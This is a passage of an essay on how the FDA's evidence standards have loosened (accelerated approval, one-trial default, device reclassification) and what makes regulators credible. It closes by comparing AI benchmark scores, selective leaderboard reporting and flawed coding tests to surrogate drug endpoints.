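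A related rule shows that a duty can have little effect when nobody enforces it. Companies that take more than a year to post a trial's results can be fined up to $10,000 a day. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, report that by 2021 the FDA had issued four notices of noncompliance and collected no money. The uncollected fines totalled an estimated $19 billion.

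The timing of a confirmatory trial seems to matter a lot. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished sooner when they had begun the trial before accelerated approval. This may be partly because better-organised companies start early. But patients are also reluctant to join a trial in which they might not get a drug that their doctor can already prescribe. A 2022 law lets the FDA require a trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency has also become quicker to act on bad results. The time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period that Liu and colleagues studied. Edward Cliff, who worked on that study, warned in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" once it converts a drug to regular approval.

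But some patients lived longer because they didn't have to wait. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received a cancer drug during its early-access period. Naci and colleagues combined those numbers with survival figures from the trials and estimated a gain of about 76,000 years of life, or roughly five months per patient.

Three of the 90 approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of that gain. More than half of the patients took a drug for a use in which no trial had shown longer survival, and 17% took one for a use that the company later withdrew. Medicare spent about $263,000 for each extra year of life. The totals are approximate because the estimate depends on simple survival curves and on insurance records that don't always show which cancer a drug was treating.

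If the FDA had required survival data from the start, it would have kept many ineffective treatments away from patients, but it would also have delayed the three that did most of the good. It couldn't have known in advance which three those were. The strongest criticism of accelerated approval is therefore that the FDA often fails to find out afterwards whether the drugs work, rather than that it approves them early.

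### Fewer trials per drug

Over the same decades, the FDA also became more willing to approve drugs on a single pivotal trial. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) draws on the agency's files for 273 new drugs from three periods. Its results below are shares of the uses the FDA approved. "Special programmes" are schemes for serious illnesses, including accelerated approval and priority review.

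| Evidence behind the approval | 1995–97 | 2005–07 | 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pivotal trials | 81% | 60% | 53% |
| At least two, within special programmes | 75% | 53% | 38% |
| At least two, outside special programmes | 83% | 70% | 74% |
| Only trials with no comparison group | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| At least one trial lasting six months or more | 26% | 35% | 46% |

The evidence got worse by two of these measures, the number of trials and the use of comparison groups. It got better by another, the length of trials, because longer trials can reveal benefits that fade and harms that take time to appear. For drugs outside the special programmes, the change in the number of trials was too small to distinguish from chance, while the typical number of patients behind an approval more than doubled, from 805 to 1,740. The evidence for these drugs was arguably better in 2017 than in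 1995.

The decline was concentrated in the special programmes, which grew from about a quarter of approved uses in the first period to about 60% in the last. If approvals inside and outside the programmes had each kept their 1990s rate of two-trial support, this growth would have lowered the overall share only from 81% to about 78%. Most of the decline happened because the FDA increasingly accepted one trial within the programmes.

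This could be because the FDA became more lenient or because the drugs changed. Drugs for rare diseases rose from 13% of approved uses to 38%, and companies may struggle to find enough patients for even one large trial of these drugs. *Quality and quantity of data used by Health Canada* found that the median number of pivotal trials per drug also fell in Canada, from two to one within about a decade. This suggests that the drugs changed, but companies usually send the same trials to regulators in different countries, so the Canadian finding isn't independent evidence.

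In the newest count, Narayan and colleagues found that 69% of the new drugs approved in 2024 rested on one trial and only 6% on three or more. For 2016, they found that 59% rested on three or more. That 2016 figure is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zhang's team that nearly half of the uses approved in 2015–17 had fewer than two pivotal trials. Narayan and colleagues also counted "closely related studies" that the FDA cited, which may have inflated their early figures. The high share of single-trial approvals in 2024 is believable, but the share resting on three or more trials probably fell less steeply than it appears. Narayan and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that encouraged flexibility, caused the change.

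### Medical devices in lighter classes

The best evidence that easing rules can be harmless, or even helpful, comes from medical devices. The FDA puts devices into three classes. The maker of a Class III device, such as a heart valve, generally has to submit clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most Class II devices, the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a less strictly regulated class.

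In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared device types the FDA had moved with similar types it had left alone, before and after each change. Companies developed more new devices in the types that were moved, and the devices were better by measures based partly on patents. More firms entered, especially small and inexperienced ones, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. Rogers found no measurable rise in deaths or serious injuries from defective devices, and the rate of harm fell in some of the types that were moved.

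Rogers suggests that lawsuits partly replaced regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a Class III device protects its maker from many claims under state law. A company whose device moves to Class II loses most of that protection, so it faces greater legal risk if it sells a dangerous product. If this is right, strict approval had been weakening another safeguard, and easing it had a small or even positive net effect.

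This is a better test than most, because it has a comparison group and covers many types of device. But the FDA chooses to move devices it believes it understands well, so the results don't show what would happen if it moved the riskiest ones. Injury reports are also incomplete, because hospitals and companies don't always notice or report injuries. And an average can hide a rare disaster. The ASR metal hip reached American patients through the substantial-equivalence route, without a clinical trial of its own, and surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide when its maker recalled it in 2010.

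Rogers measured inventions, prices and injuries rather than the quality of the evidence behind each device. Companies that no longer had to submit clinical data may well have collected less of it. His results suggest that, for fairly familiar devices, this may not harm patients. They are weaker evidence on whether the devices worked, because an injured patient can sue, but someone whose device neither helped nor harmed them may never realise that anything went wrong.

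In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. In the years they examined, the United States required larger clinical trials of stents than the European Union did. European doctors therefore had more models to choose from and got them sooner, but knew less about each one.

In Europe, doctors' use of a new stent shifted over time as they learned how good it was. In the United States, use was steadier from the start, presumably because doctors had already learned much of what they needed to know from the trials. Grennan and Town used these patterns to estimate how much uncertainty the trials removed and what that was worth to patients, and weighed that against the drawbacks of waiting and of having fewer models. They concluded that the American requirements were close to the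 best balance and that Europe would have gained from more testing before sale. They also found that good monitoring after sale could justify earlier access, if it produced information as reliable as a trial's.

That last condition is hard to meet, given the record of confirmatory cancer trials. The study also covers a single product that specialists use in large numbers, which makes learning from experience unusually easy. If each doctor used a device only twice a year, doctors would learn less from experience and a trial would be worth more. The estimate of quality is also based on what doctors chose, so it is only as reliable as their judgment.

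Rogers's findings are compatible with Grennan and Town's, because a requirement can be worthwhile for new stents and wasteful for a device that has been in use for twenty years.

### One trial by default

The policy that Prasad and Makary announced in February 2026 is the most direct recent case of easing, at least on paper. Since 1997, the FDA has been able to approve a drug on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and the new policy makes that the default. Prasad and Makary think this matters because people and institutions tend to stick with defaults. They expect the change to bring a "surge in drug development".

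They cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug, to support their view that laboratory work can stand in for a second trial. The FDA approved it in 2001 because it brought patients' blood counts back to normal, and its effect on deaths later showed up in national cancer statistics. The FDA may still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is vague, or if the trial has a weakness or measures a short-term or surrogate outcome.

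Imatinib is an awkward example for this policy because its own approval rested on a surrogate. It was also chosen after it was known to work. Most drugs that reach phase 3 have a persuasive account of how they act, yet by the FDA's figures at least 70% of phase 3 drugs go no further. Confirmatory evidence can replace a trial only if drugs that don't work usually lack it. If 90% of working drugs and 45% of inert ones have encouraging laboratory results, those results only double the odds that a drug works, whereas a positive trial in the previous section's example multiplied the odds by 36.

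Prasad and Makary have a stronger argument when they say that two trials offer less protection than people assume. *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19* points out that US law doesn't limit how many trials a company may run to get two successes. If a company ran ten trials of an inert drug, the chance that at least two would succeed by luck is about 2.5%, the same as the chance of one trial succeeding by luck if it ran only one. Reviewers would see the unsuccessful trials and might well refuse the drug, but the FDA has approved antidepressants even though about half of the trials behind them did not succeed.

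Former officials disagreed about how much was wrong with the policy. Al-Faruque reports that Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, thought the factors listed in the article were reasonable and noted that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial. He had worked on heart drug trials so large that a single one essentially met the statistical standard of two. A trial that large reduces the risk of a chance result but doesn't protect against a flaw in its design. Califf's main complaint was that a short journal article could not cover all the details a policy needs, including how the FDA would monitor drugs after approval.

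Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, was much harsher. He asked who had been consulted about the decision and what data it was based on, and worried that reviewers could not apply a policy whose reasoning nobody had explained to them. He also asked whether regulators abroad would lower their standards to match, and pointed out that a company relying on one trial can also be rejected faster. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre for years, said that the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving the agency.

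The strongest warning about substance predates the announcement. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine and one of Liu's co-authors, had worked with Jonathan Darrow and Jerry Avorn to trace how the FDA's standards gradually softened. The results for cancer drugs show the risk of accepting less evidence before approval and counting on getting the rest later. Prasad and Makary also promise better data after approval, but companies have a poor record of providing it.

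The policy was still in place in early December 2026, after Makary's departure. It had appeared in draft guidance in June, and on 3 December *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column in the trade publication Clinical Supply Leader, advised companies on how to plan for it.

It is too early to measure the effects. Trials and reviews take years, so companies planned nearly all the trials behind this year's approvals under the old default. If more ineffective drugs are approved, identifying them will take even longer. The total number of single-trial approvals won't be very informative, because it was already so high. A change would be easier to see outside the special programmes, where about three-quarters of approved uses still had two pivotal trials in 2015–17. Those drugs mostly treat more common conditions, for which companies could find enough patients for a second trial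 but may now choose not to run one.

### Removing a test, postponing it or replacing it

Whether easing made the evidence worse depended mostly on what happened to the test that a company no longer had to pass before selling.

The antibody waiver and the supplement law removed an outside check on sellers' claims without replacing it, and many sellers offered little good evidence. Buyers had trouble judging either kind of product for themselves. For example, they couldn't tell by looking at an antibody test's result whether it was correct.

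Accelerated approval postpones the decisive test. That test may then never happen, because the company is already earning money and the regulator has less power over it. The FDA can make this less likely by requiring the confirmatory trial to be under way at approval, insisting that it measure survival or quality of life, and withdrawing drugs that fail.

Device reclassification replaced clinical evidence with a comparison to products that doctors already knew, backed by the threat of lawsuits. The government's antibody panel was also a replacement, and a better test than the sellers' own checks, because a laboratory with nothing to sell tested every product on known samples. The device comparison relied on a long record for similar devices, and the panel relied on stored blood with known antibody status. A regulator dealing with a really new kind of product may have neither.

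If companies respond to the one-trial default by running the same trial as before and skipping the second, the FDA will have removed a test. If reviewers use their position to get one larger trial with an up-to-date comparison treatment, the FDA may have replaced two mediocre tests with a good one. To find out which happened, researchers will have to compare the size, comparison groups and endpoints of the single trials that the FDA accepted before and after February 2026.

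## Does strictness make an expert institution credible?

More than half of new drugs now reach the US market on one pivotal trial, so the FDA's approval may deserve less weight than it used to. How much less depends on what makes an expert institution credible, and one answer is strictness. If an agency approved every application, nobody could use its approval to tell good drugs from bad ones. In the earlier example, a positive trial was strong evidence only because 97.5% of inert drugs failed.

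Officials also show that they can withstand pressure when they refuse to approve a drug, because the company will complain to Congress and patients who wanted the drug may protest. They can't easily show this by approving drugs.

### An agency with several audiences

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has built a theory of the FDA around this idea. In *Reputation and Power* (2007), the outline of a long history of the agency, he argues that the FDA's power and its reputation feed each other. The public came to see the agency as a protector, while scientists saw an accurate judge of evidence and drug companies saw a police officer. Politicians and doctors who wanted something from drug policy reinforced the protector image by repeatedly appealing to it.

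Carpenter traces much of the FDA's image to Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he calls it the most vivid event in building that image. Congress then gave the agency more power, and companies had more reason to fear it.

Carpenter described three kinds of FDA power in an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010). The FDA can order a company to do something, such as open its factory to inspectors. It can also veto a drug, and this power has an effect even when the agency doesn't use it, because companies quietly abandon drugs in phase 2 if they expect a refusal. Finally, it shapes how scientists think. Researchers around the world now test drugs in three phases, largely because FDA officials set trials up that way.

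This history gives only limited support to the idea that strictness makes an institution credible. Kelsey became a hero because thalidomide turned out to cause terrible harm. If it had been harmless, critics of the drug lag might now cite her refusal to approve it as needless delay. The FDA earned its reputation by being right as well as strict, and a strict agency that was often wrong would presumably have earned a different one. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the finished book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but finds it less useful for explaining why regulators act as they do.

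Carpenter's own examples of damage also have little to do with how much proof the FDA demanded. He told Pharmaceutical Executive that the agency looked "inconsistent and obsequious" when it reversed its longstanding position on whether federal approval should override state law, a change that would have protected companies from lawsuits. He also thought user fees had added to the problem.

### What a gate tells a buyer

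In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) state part of the argument mathematically. They ask whether approval regulation could lead people to use a product more even if it did nothing for safety.

The first half of the model follows Carpenter and Ting's earlier one, in which neither the company nor the regulator is sure of a product's quality. Suppose the company knows only the results of ten earlier tests. A good product passed four of them and a weak one passed three, so the company's best estimate of quality is 0.40 or 0.30. The regulator can't see which kind of product it has, and wants an expected quality of at least 0.41. The company would start selling if there were no regulator, because tests cost money and it profits from either product. The regulator makes it run new tests in public. One success raises the estimate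 for the good product to 5 out of 11, or 0.45. The same result raises the weak product's estimate to only 4 out of 11, or 0.36, so it needs a second success to reach 5 out of 12, just under 0.42.

If weak products are common, the regulator sometimes refuses a product with only one successful test, and some companies then test again. These companies produce more information than they wanted to, even though the regulator cares only about quality.

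In the second half, buyers use one product at a time and learn from experience. A buyer's estimate of a product after using it for time t is:

(b ÷ v + X ÷ s) ÷ (1 ÷ v + t ÷ s)

Here b is the buyer's first impression, v is how uncertain it is, X is the total benefit experienced so far, and s is how noisy that experience is. After t periods of use, the remaining uncertainty is 1 ÷ (1 ÷ v + t ÷ s). If s is 1, a buyer who starts with an uncertainty of 1 needs four periods to reduce it to 0.2. A buyer who starts at 0.25, because someone has already tested the product, needs only one.

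Carpenter and colleagues conclude that buyers in a regulated market move to better products sooner, sometimes even when an unregulated rival looks better at first. These buyers also respond more to price, because they worry less about what they are getting.

The result is surprising because the buyers in this model don't mind risk. If they lost nothing by dropping a bad product, they should find an uncertain one attractive, since it might turn out to be excellent. Carpenter's slides for a talk on the model (*Approval Regulation*, 2009) supply the missing condition, that buyers must lose something when they switch products. This is reasonable for medicines, because a patient who tries the wrong one may lose months of treatment, but less so for products people can swap in a minute.

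### When removing the gate shrinks the market

The model compares markets with and without a gate, but doesn't cover the effect of a government removing one. A simple example shows what that effect depends on. Suppose a drug that works is worth $100 to a patient and an inert one is worth nothing. Each costs $15 to make, and the required trials add $30 to the price. With the gate, 80% of drugs work, so a patient would pay up to $80 for a drug that sells at $45.

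Without the gate, the price falls to $15. If only 10% of the drugs on sale then work, nobody who knows this will pay more than $10, so the market closes. If 60% work, patients gain $45 on average without the gate, compared with $35 with it. So removing a gate to free a market shrinks it instead when most untested products are poor, buyers can't tell the good ones from the poor ones, and buyers know the gate is gone.

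The effect in this example depends on average quality, as it does with Akerlof's used cars. Carpenter and colleagues found an additional effect, in which buyers in their model hesitate over untested products even when these are as good on average as tested ones.

In the slides, Carpenter proposes testing whether people buy more or less after a government introduces this kind of rule. The best evidence then available came from the economist Marc Law, who found that Americans ate more of the foods their states had begun to regulate in the early twentieth century. But most of those laws didn't require approval before sale, and states may have regulated foods that were already becoming popular. The stent study by Grennan and Town offers better support, since doctors with more trial evidence used new stents more steadily.

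The model also assumes that people trust the regulator, since its buyers see the test results and believe them. Carpenter and colleagues say that much of the benefit disappears if people think the regulator is "being duped, is colluding with the Firm, or is otherwise negligent". The model explains what strictness can do for a regulator that people already trust, but not how the regulator gained that trust.

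### Could conduct matter more?

The rival view is that an institution earns credibility through its conduct, by applying the same rules to everyone, explaining its decisions openly, and keeping politicians and companies out of them. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines reputation to include beliefs about an organisation's intentions and history as well as its abilities. A high bar is weak evidence of an agency's intentions, because the agency could have set it to please a minister who dislikes a product or to protect a favoured company from competition.

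The two views often predict the same thing, so most episodes can't decide between them.

| What the agency does | If strictness earns trust | If conduct earns trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a drug against its advisers' judgment | Trust falls | Trust falls |
| Pauses a product over a rare harm | Trust rises | Depends on how openly it explains the pause |
| Raises its standard for one kind of product without a convincing reason | Trust rises | Trust falls |
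| Lowers its standard openly and for everyone | Trust falls | Trust mostly holds |

These predictions concern public trust, which is easier to measure than credibility.

### Vaccines, labels and pauses

The COVID-19 vaccines first reached Americans under emergency use authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval. In July 2020, before any vaccine existed, Sarah Kreps and colleagues showed 1,971 American adults pairs of imaginary vaccines with randomly varied features. People were about 3 percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine if it had emergency authorisation rather than full approval. They were 16 points more likely to choose one if it was 90% effective rather than 50%.

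People preferred the stricter label, but not by much. The experiment probably understates a label's effect in real life, because it told people how effective each vaccine was, and a label is most useful to someone who doesn't know that.

Polls suggested a larger effect. In June 2021 the health research group KFF found that 31% of unvaccinated adults said they would be more likely to get vaccinated if a vaccine won full approval. Yet about two-thirds of all adults either thought the vaccines already had full approval or weren't sure. KFF suspected that people who cited approval were expressing a general worry about safety. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine that August. When KFF then asked newly vaccinated people for their reasons, they cited the Delta variant, crowded hospitals and sick acquaintances more often than the approval.

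Pausing a vaccine is a strict decision, so pauses also test whether strictness makes an institution credible. In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which gives health advice but doesn't approve drugs, recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They had found six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million people who had received it. In polls by *The Economist* and YouGov, the share of Americans who thought the vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% within days. The pause ended after 11 days, but that didn't restore the vaccine's reputation.

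European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. YouGov found that the share of people calling it unsafe rose to 55% in Germany and 61% in France. In Britain, whose regulator kept it in use, 77% still thought it safe. Britain differed in other ways too. Scientists at Oxford had developed the vaccine, and millions of Britons had already received it.

These polls asked about the vaccines rather than the agencies, and a regulator's caution might raise trust in the regulator while lowering trust in the product. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Telling people frankly about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. These results fit the conduct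 view better, because the researchers varied only what people heard and not how strict any regulator had been.

Losing confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was also partly reasonable. In 2022 the FDA restricted its use because of the clotting risk.

### The drug that hospitals refused

One trial favoured aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, and an almost identical one did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

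The FDA approved the drug the following June anyway. It used accelerated approval, on the grounds that aducanumab cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Officials had told the panel they weren't relying on amyloid as a surrogate. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim. The label at first covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later.

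Biogen, the manufacturer, priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai, two large hospital systems, said they wouldn't give it to patients. The Department of Veterans Affairs left it off its list of recommended drugs, and several private insurers declined to cover it. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to people in clinical trials. Biogen sold about $3 million of the drug in 2021 and gave up on it in 2024.

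Price explains part of this, because an expensive drug for a common disease worries any insurer. It explains the hospitals' refusal less well, since hospitals can earn money by infusing costly drugs. Their doctors had read the same trials as the advisers and reached much the same conclusion.

Lecanemab, a similar drug that also clears amyloid, had stronger evidence. A trial of about 1,800 people found that it modestly slowed their decline. Based on this evidence, a panel backed it 6–0, and the FDA gave it regular approval in July 2023. Medicare widened its coverage the same day, provided that doctors entered patients in a registry. It had already announced that coverage for this class of drugs would depend on whether they had accelerated or regular approval.

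That is good evidence that strictness matters to professionals, who can see how much proof supports a decision. It doesn't rule out the conduct view, because the FDA also followed its usual process more closely with lecanemab than with aducanumab. A 2022 congressional investigation found the aducanumab approval "rife with irregularities", including unusually close contact between agency staff and Biogen. Doctors also kept prescribing other approved drugs, so their distrust of this one decision didn't extend to the agency as a whole.

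### A stricter and looser FDA

Since early 2025 the FDA has become stricter with some products and looser with others, which should help show which of the two views is right. In May 2025 Makary and Prasad said the agency would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving COVID boosters for most healthy people under 65. That August it limited the updated vaccines to older people and those at higher risk. But in January 2026 it let more health wearables and medical software be sold without review, and a month later it made one pivotal trial the default for new drugs.

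In the same month as the one-trial announcement, the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. Moderna had tested it on about 40,000 adults, but the agency objected that the comparison group had received a standard-dose flu shot rather than the stronger one recommended for older people. The objection had some scientific merit. About a week later, after meeting with Moderna, the agency agreed to review the vaccine. Critics could reasonably ask whether the FDA would have refused to review a different kind of product whose trial had the same weakness.

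The people making these decisions also kept changing. Prasad resigned in March and Makary stepped down in May (Rozansky 2026, *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*). President Trump nominated Heidi Overton as commissioner in August, then withdrew her nomination in November, "at the eleventh hour" according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner for the second time. Gardner reports that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

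Many reviewers have left too. The health department announced in March 2025 that it would cut 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it would spare reviewers and inspectors, but early retirements and resignations followed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 open posts in November 2026. It was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions while companies found it harder to deal with. An agency that loses experienced reviewers is more likely to miss something, which makes it less credible even if its official standard of proof stays the same and the public never hears about the departures.

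Public trust has fallen as well. Rozansky reports that confidence in the FDA as a source of health information dropped significantly in 2025, while people remained confident in their own healthcare providers. KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 56% of adults had little or no confidence in agencies such as the CDC and FDA to make recommendations about childhood vaccine schedules. In October, *Americans' Confidence in Food Safety Drops to New Low* (Saad, 2026) reported that confidence in the government to keep groceries safe was the lowest Gallup had recorded.

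Tougher treatment of vaccines doesn't seem to have raised confidence in the agencies' judgment of them, as it should have if strictness alone earned trust. But these polls are an imprecise test. KFF's question also covered the CDC, which normally sets the vaccine schedule. Trust was also already falling before these changes, and KFF (2026) describes large declines in trust in federal health agencies between 2020 and early 2026.

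The CDC is a useful comparison because it has no veto to tighten or relax. *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50% trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. The share fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. When asked about federal health agencies generally, 68% said leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on recommendations. That is a complaint about independence, although people who already disliked the leaders were probably more likely to make it.

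The party split appears well beyond health. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Both groups were judging the same agencies, so party loyalty must explain much of the change. If the agencies became less reliable, Republicans' trust should have fallen too, though some may have been too distrustful to begin with.

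### Trust that a product hasn't earned

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, meaning that people should rely on institutions that are competent, honest and reliable, and not on those that aren't. A campaign that restored confidence in the FDA without replacing its lost reviewers would not achieve that aim.

People can trust a check that never took place, as many do with dietary supplements. In a 2002 Harris poll, 59% of Americans believed that a government agency such as the FDA had to approve supplements before companies could sell them. Physicians in training made this mistake less often. Bimal Ashar and colleagues (2007) tested 335 of them, and about a third didn't know that supplements could be sold without approval.

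This may explain why the supplement market grew after Congress loosened the rules in 1994, which otherwise seems to count against the confidence model. By the FDA's account, the market went from about $4 billion to more than $40 billion by 2019. The old rules had been weak too, but buyers who thought the government was checking these products had no reason to become more cautious. Supplement sellers in effect benefited from the credibility that drug companies had earned through trials.

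An approval that did take place can mislead too, if buyers don't know how little testing it required. Many medical devices reach patients because they resemble older ones, and aducanumab carried the same words "FDA-approved" as drugs with several good trials behind them. (A government test of an AI model could become a similar seal, however easy it was to pass.)

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin (2011) asked 2,944 American adults what they thought FDA approval meant. Thirty-nine percent believed that the agency approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approved only drugs without serious side effects. Participants then chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol, a surrogate measure. Of those given no explanation, 59% chose the drug with the better evidence, compared with 71% of those who first read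 a short note on why improving a surrogate might not lead to better health.

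## How good is the evidence behind claims about AI systems?

An AI benchmark is also a surrogate measure. Customers care about how well a model will do their own work, and a benchmark stands in for that with a fixed set of tasks, usually graded by computer. For example, OpenAI reported in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for an earlier model.

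No agency has to check a benchmark score before a company publishes it. US regulators can act after a company makes a false claim about an AI product, but if the product is a medical device, the company usually needs FDA clearance before selling it. The difference in evidence between medical AI and benchmark scores is less clear-cut than we would expect if stricter oversight produced better evidence.

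### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model, and each has a 70% chance of answering any question on a 400-question test correctly. The versions are equally good, but their scores will differ by luck. The standard deviation, which measures that spread, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. A developer that tests one version will report 70% on average. One that tests several and reports only the best will do better:

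| Versions tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 73.5% |
| 27 | 74.6% |

If a developer tests ten versions of a model on the same 400 questions and reports only the best score, that score can mislead. When every version has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, the winning version is no better than the others and would average 70% on 400 new questions. Yet a competitor's model with a 72% chance on each question would lose to the best of the ten about seven times in ten if it took the test only once.

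Developers have good reasons to try several versions, and some will really be better than others. If the true differences between versions are about as large as the differences due to luck, the best of ten will score about 75%, five points above average, and half of that gain will be real. It is a mistake to advertise the same score that was used to pick the winner. Testing the winner again on new questions would remove the half of the gain that came from luck.

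Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found developers reporting results selectively on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of chatbots. Visitors to the Arena type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. The Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they liked. In early 2025 Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

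They also tried it themselves by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other companies' models ranked in between. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. By the arithmetic above, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated roughly 20 points too high. When they entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 38 points apart, with nine models in between. Their simulations suggest bigger gains but are less convincing than the experiment with identical copies. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, which is inconsistent.

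Private testing also gave companies more of the Arena's questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, so they had an interest in the result. But the experiment is easy to repeat, and the statistical point doesn't depend on who makes it. Drug companies had gained similarly by publishing their successful antidepressant trials and leaving out others, but the FDA had a full list of the trials. Singh and colleagues had to work out the list of Meta's private versions by sampling votes from the site. They want the Arena to publish every score, including scores for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once.

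### A coding test that wore out

Even a developer that reports every score can mislead people if the test is bad. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of how well models write software. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automated tests then check whether the fault is gone. Its makers had three software developers review each problem.

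In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using the benchmark it had helped create. It had audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. It also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but it was hard to tell how much of that rise came from memorization rather than improved skill.

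The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently and now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The page also notes that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the group improved its setup, including the tools it gave the models. The same model can therefore score differently depending on who runs the test.

The benchmark also passes work it should fail. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, and found that they would have rejected many of them. Code that fixes the fault can still be hard to read, or can break something the tests don't cover. SWE-bench Verified therefore made both errors that drug regulators worry about, rejecting good solutions and approving poor ones.

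### Top scores and real work

Epoch AI then tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models on tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, using the standard they expect of human colleagues. The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The researchers give several reasons why models' benchmark scores exceed their performance on this kind of work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and developers sometimes train for them.

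In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

Other employers might get different results, because Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation and its staff did the grading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the new models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, but found it weak at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) had found the same split in the previous generation, where OpenAI's model led the overall index because it was so strong at mathematics.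 A single score hides this split, just as calling a drug "effective" means little without naming the disease. The FDA approves claims about particular uses, and AI buyers would probably benefit from asking for equally specific claims.

Buyers could also judge a score more easily if they knew what was in the training data. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have graded developers out of 100 on this sort of openness. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024. In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* put it at 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

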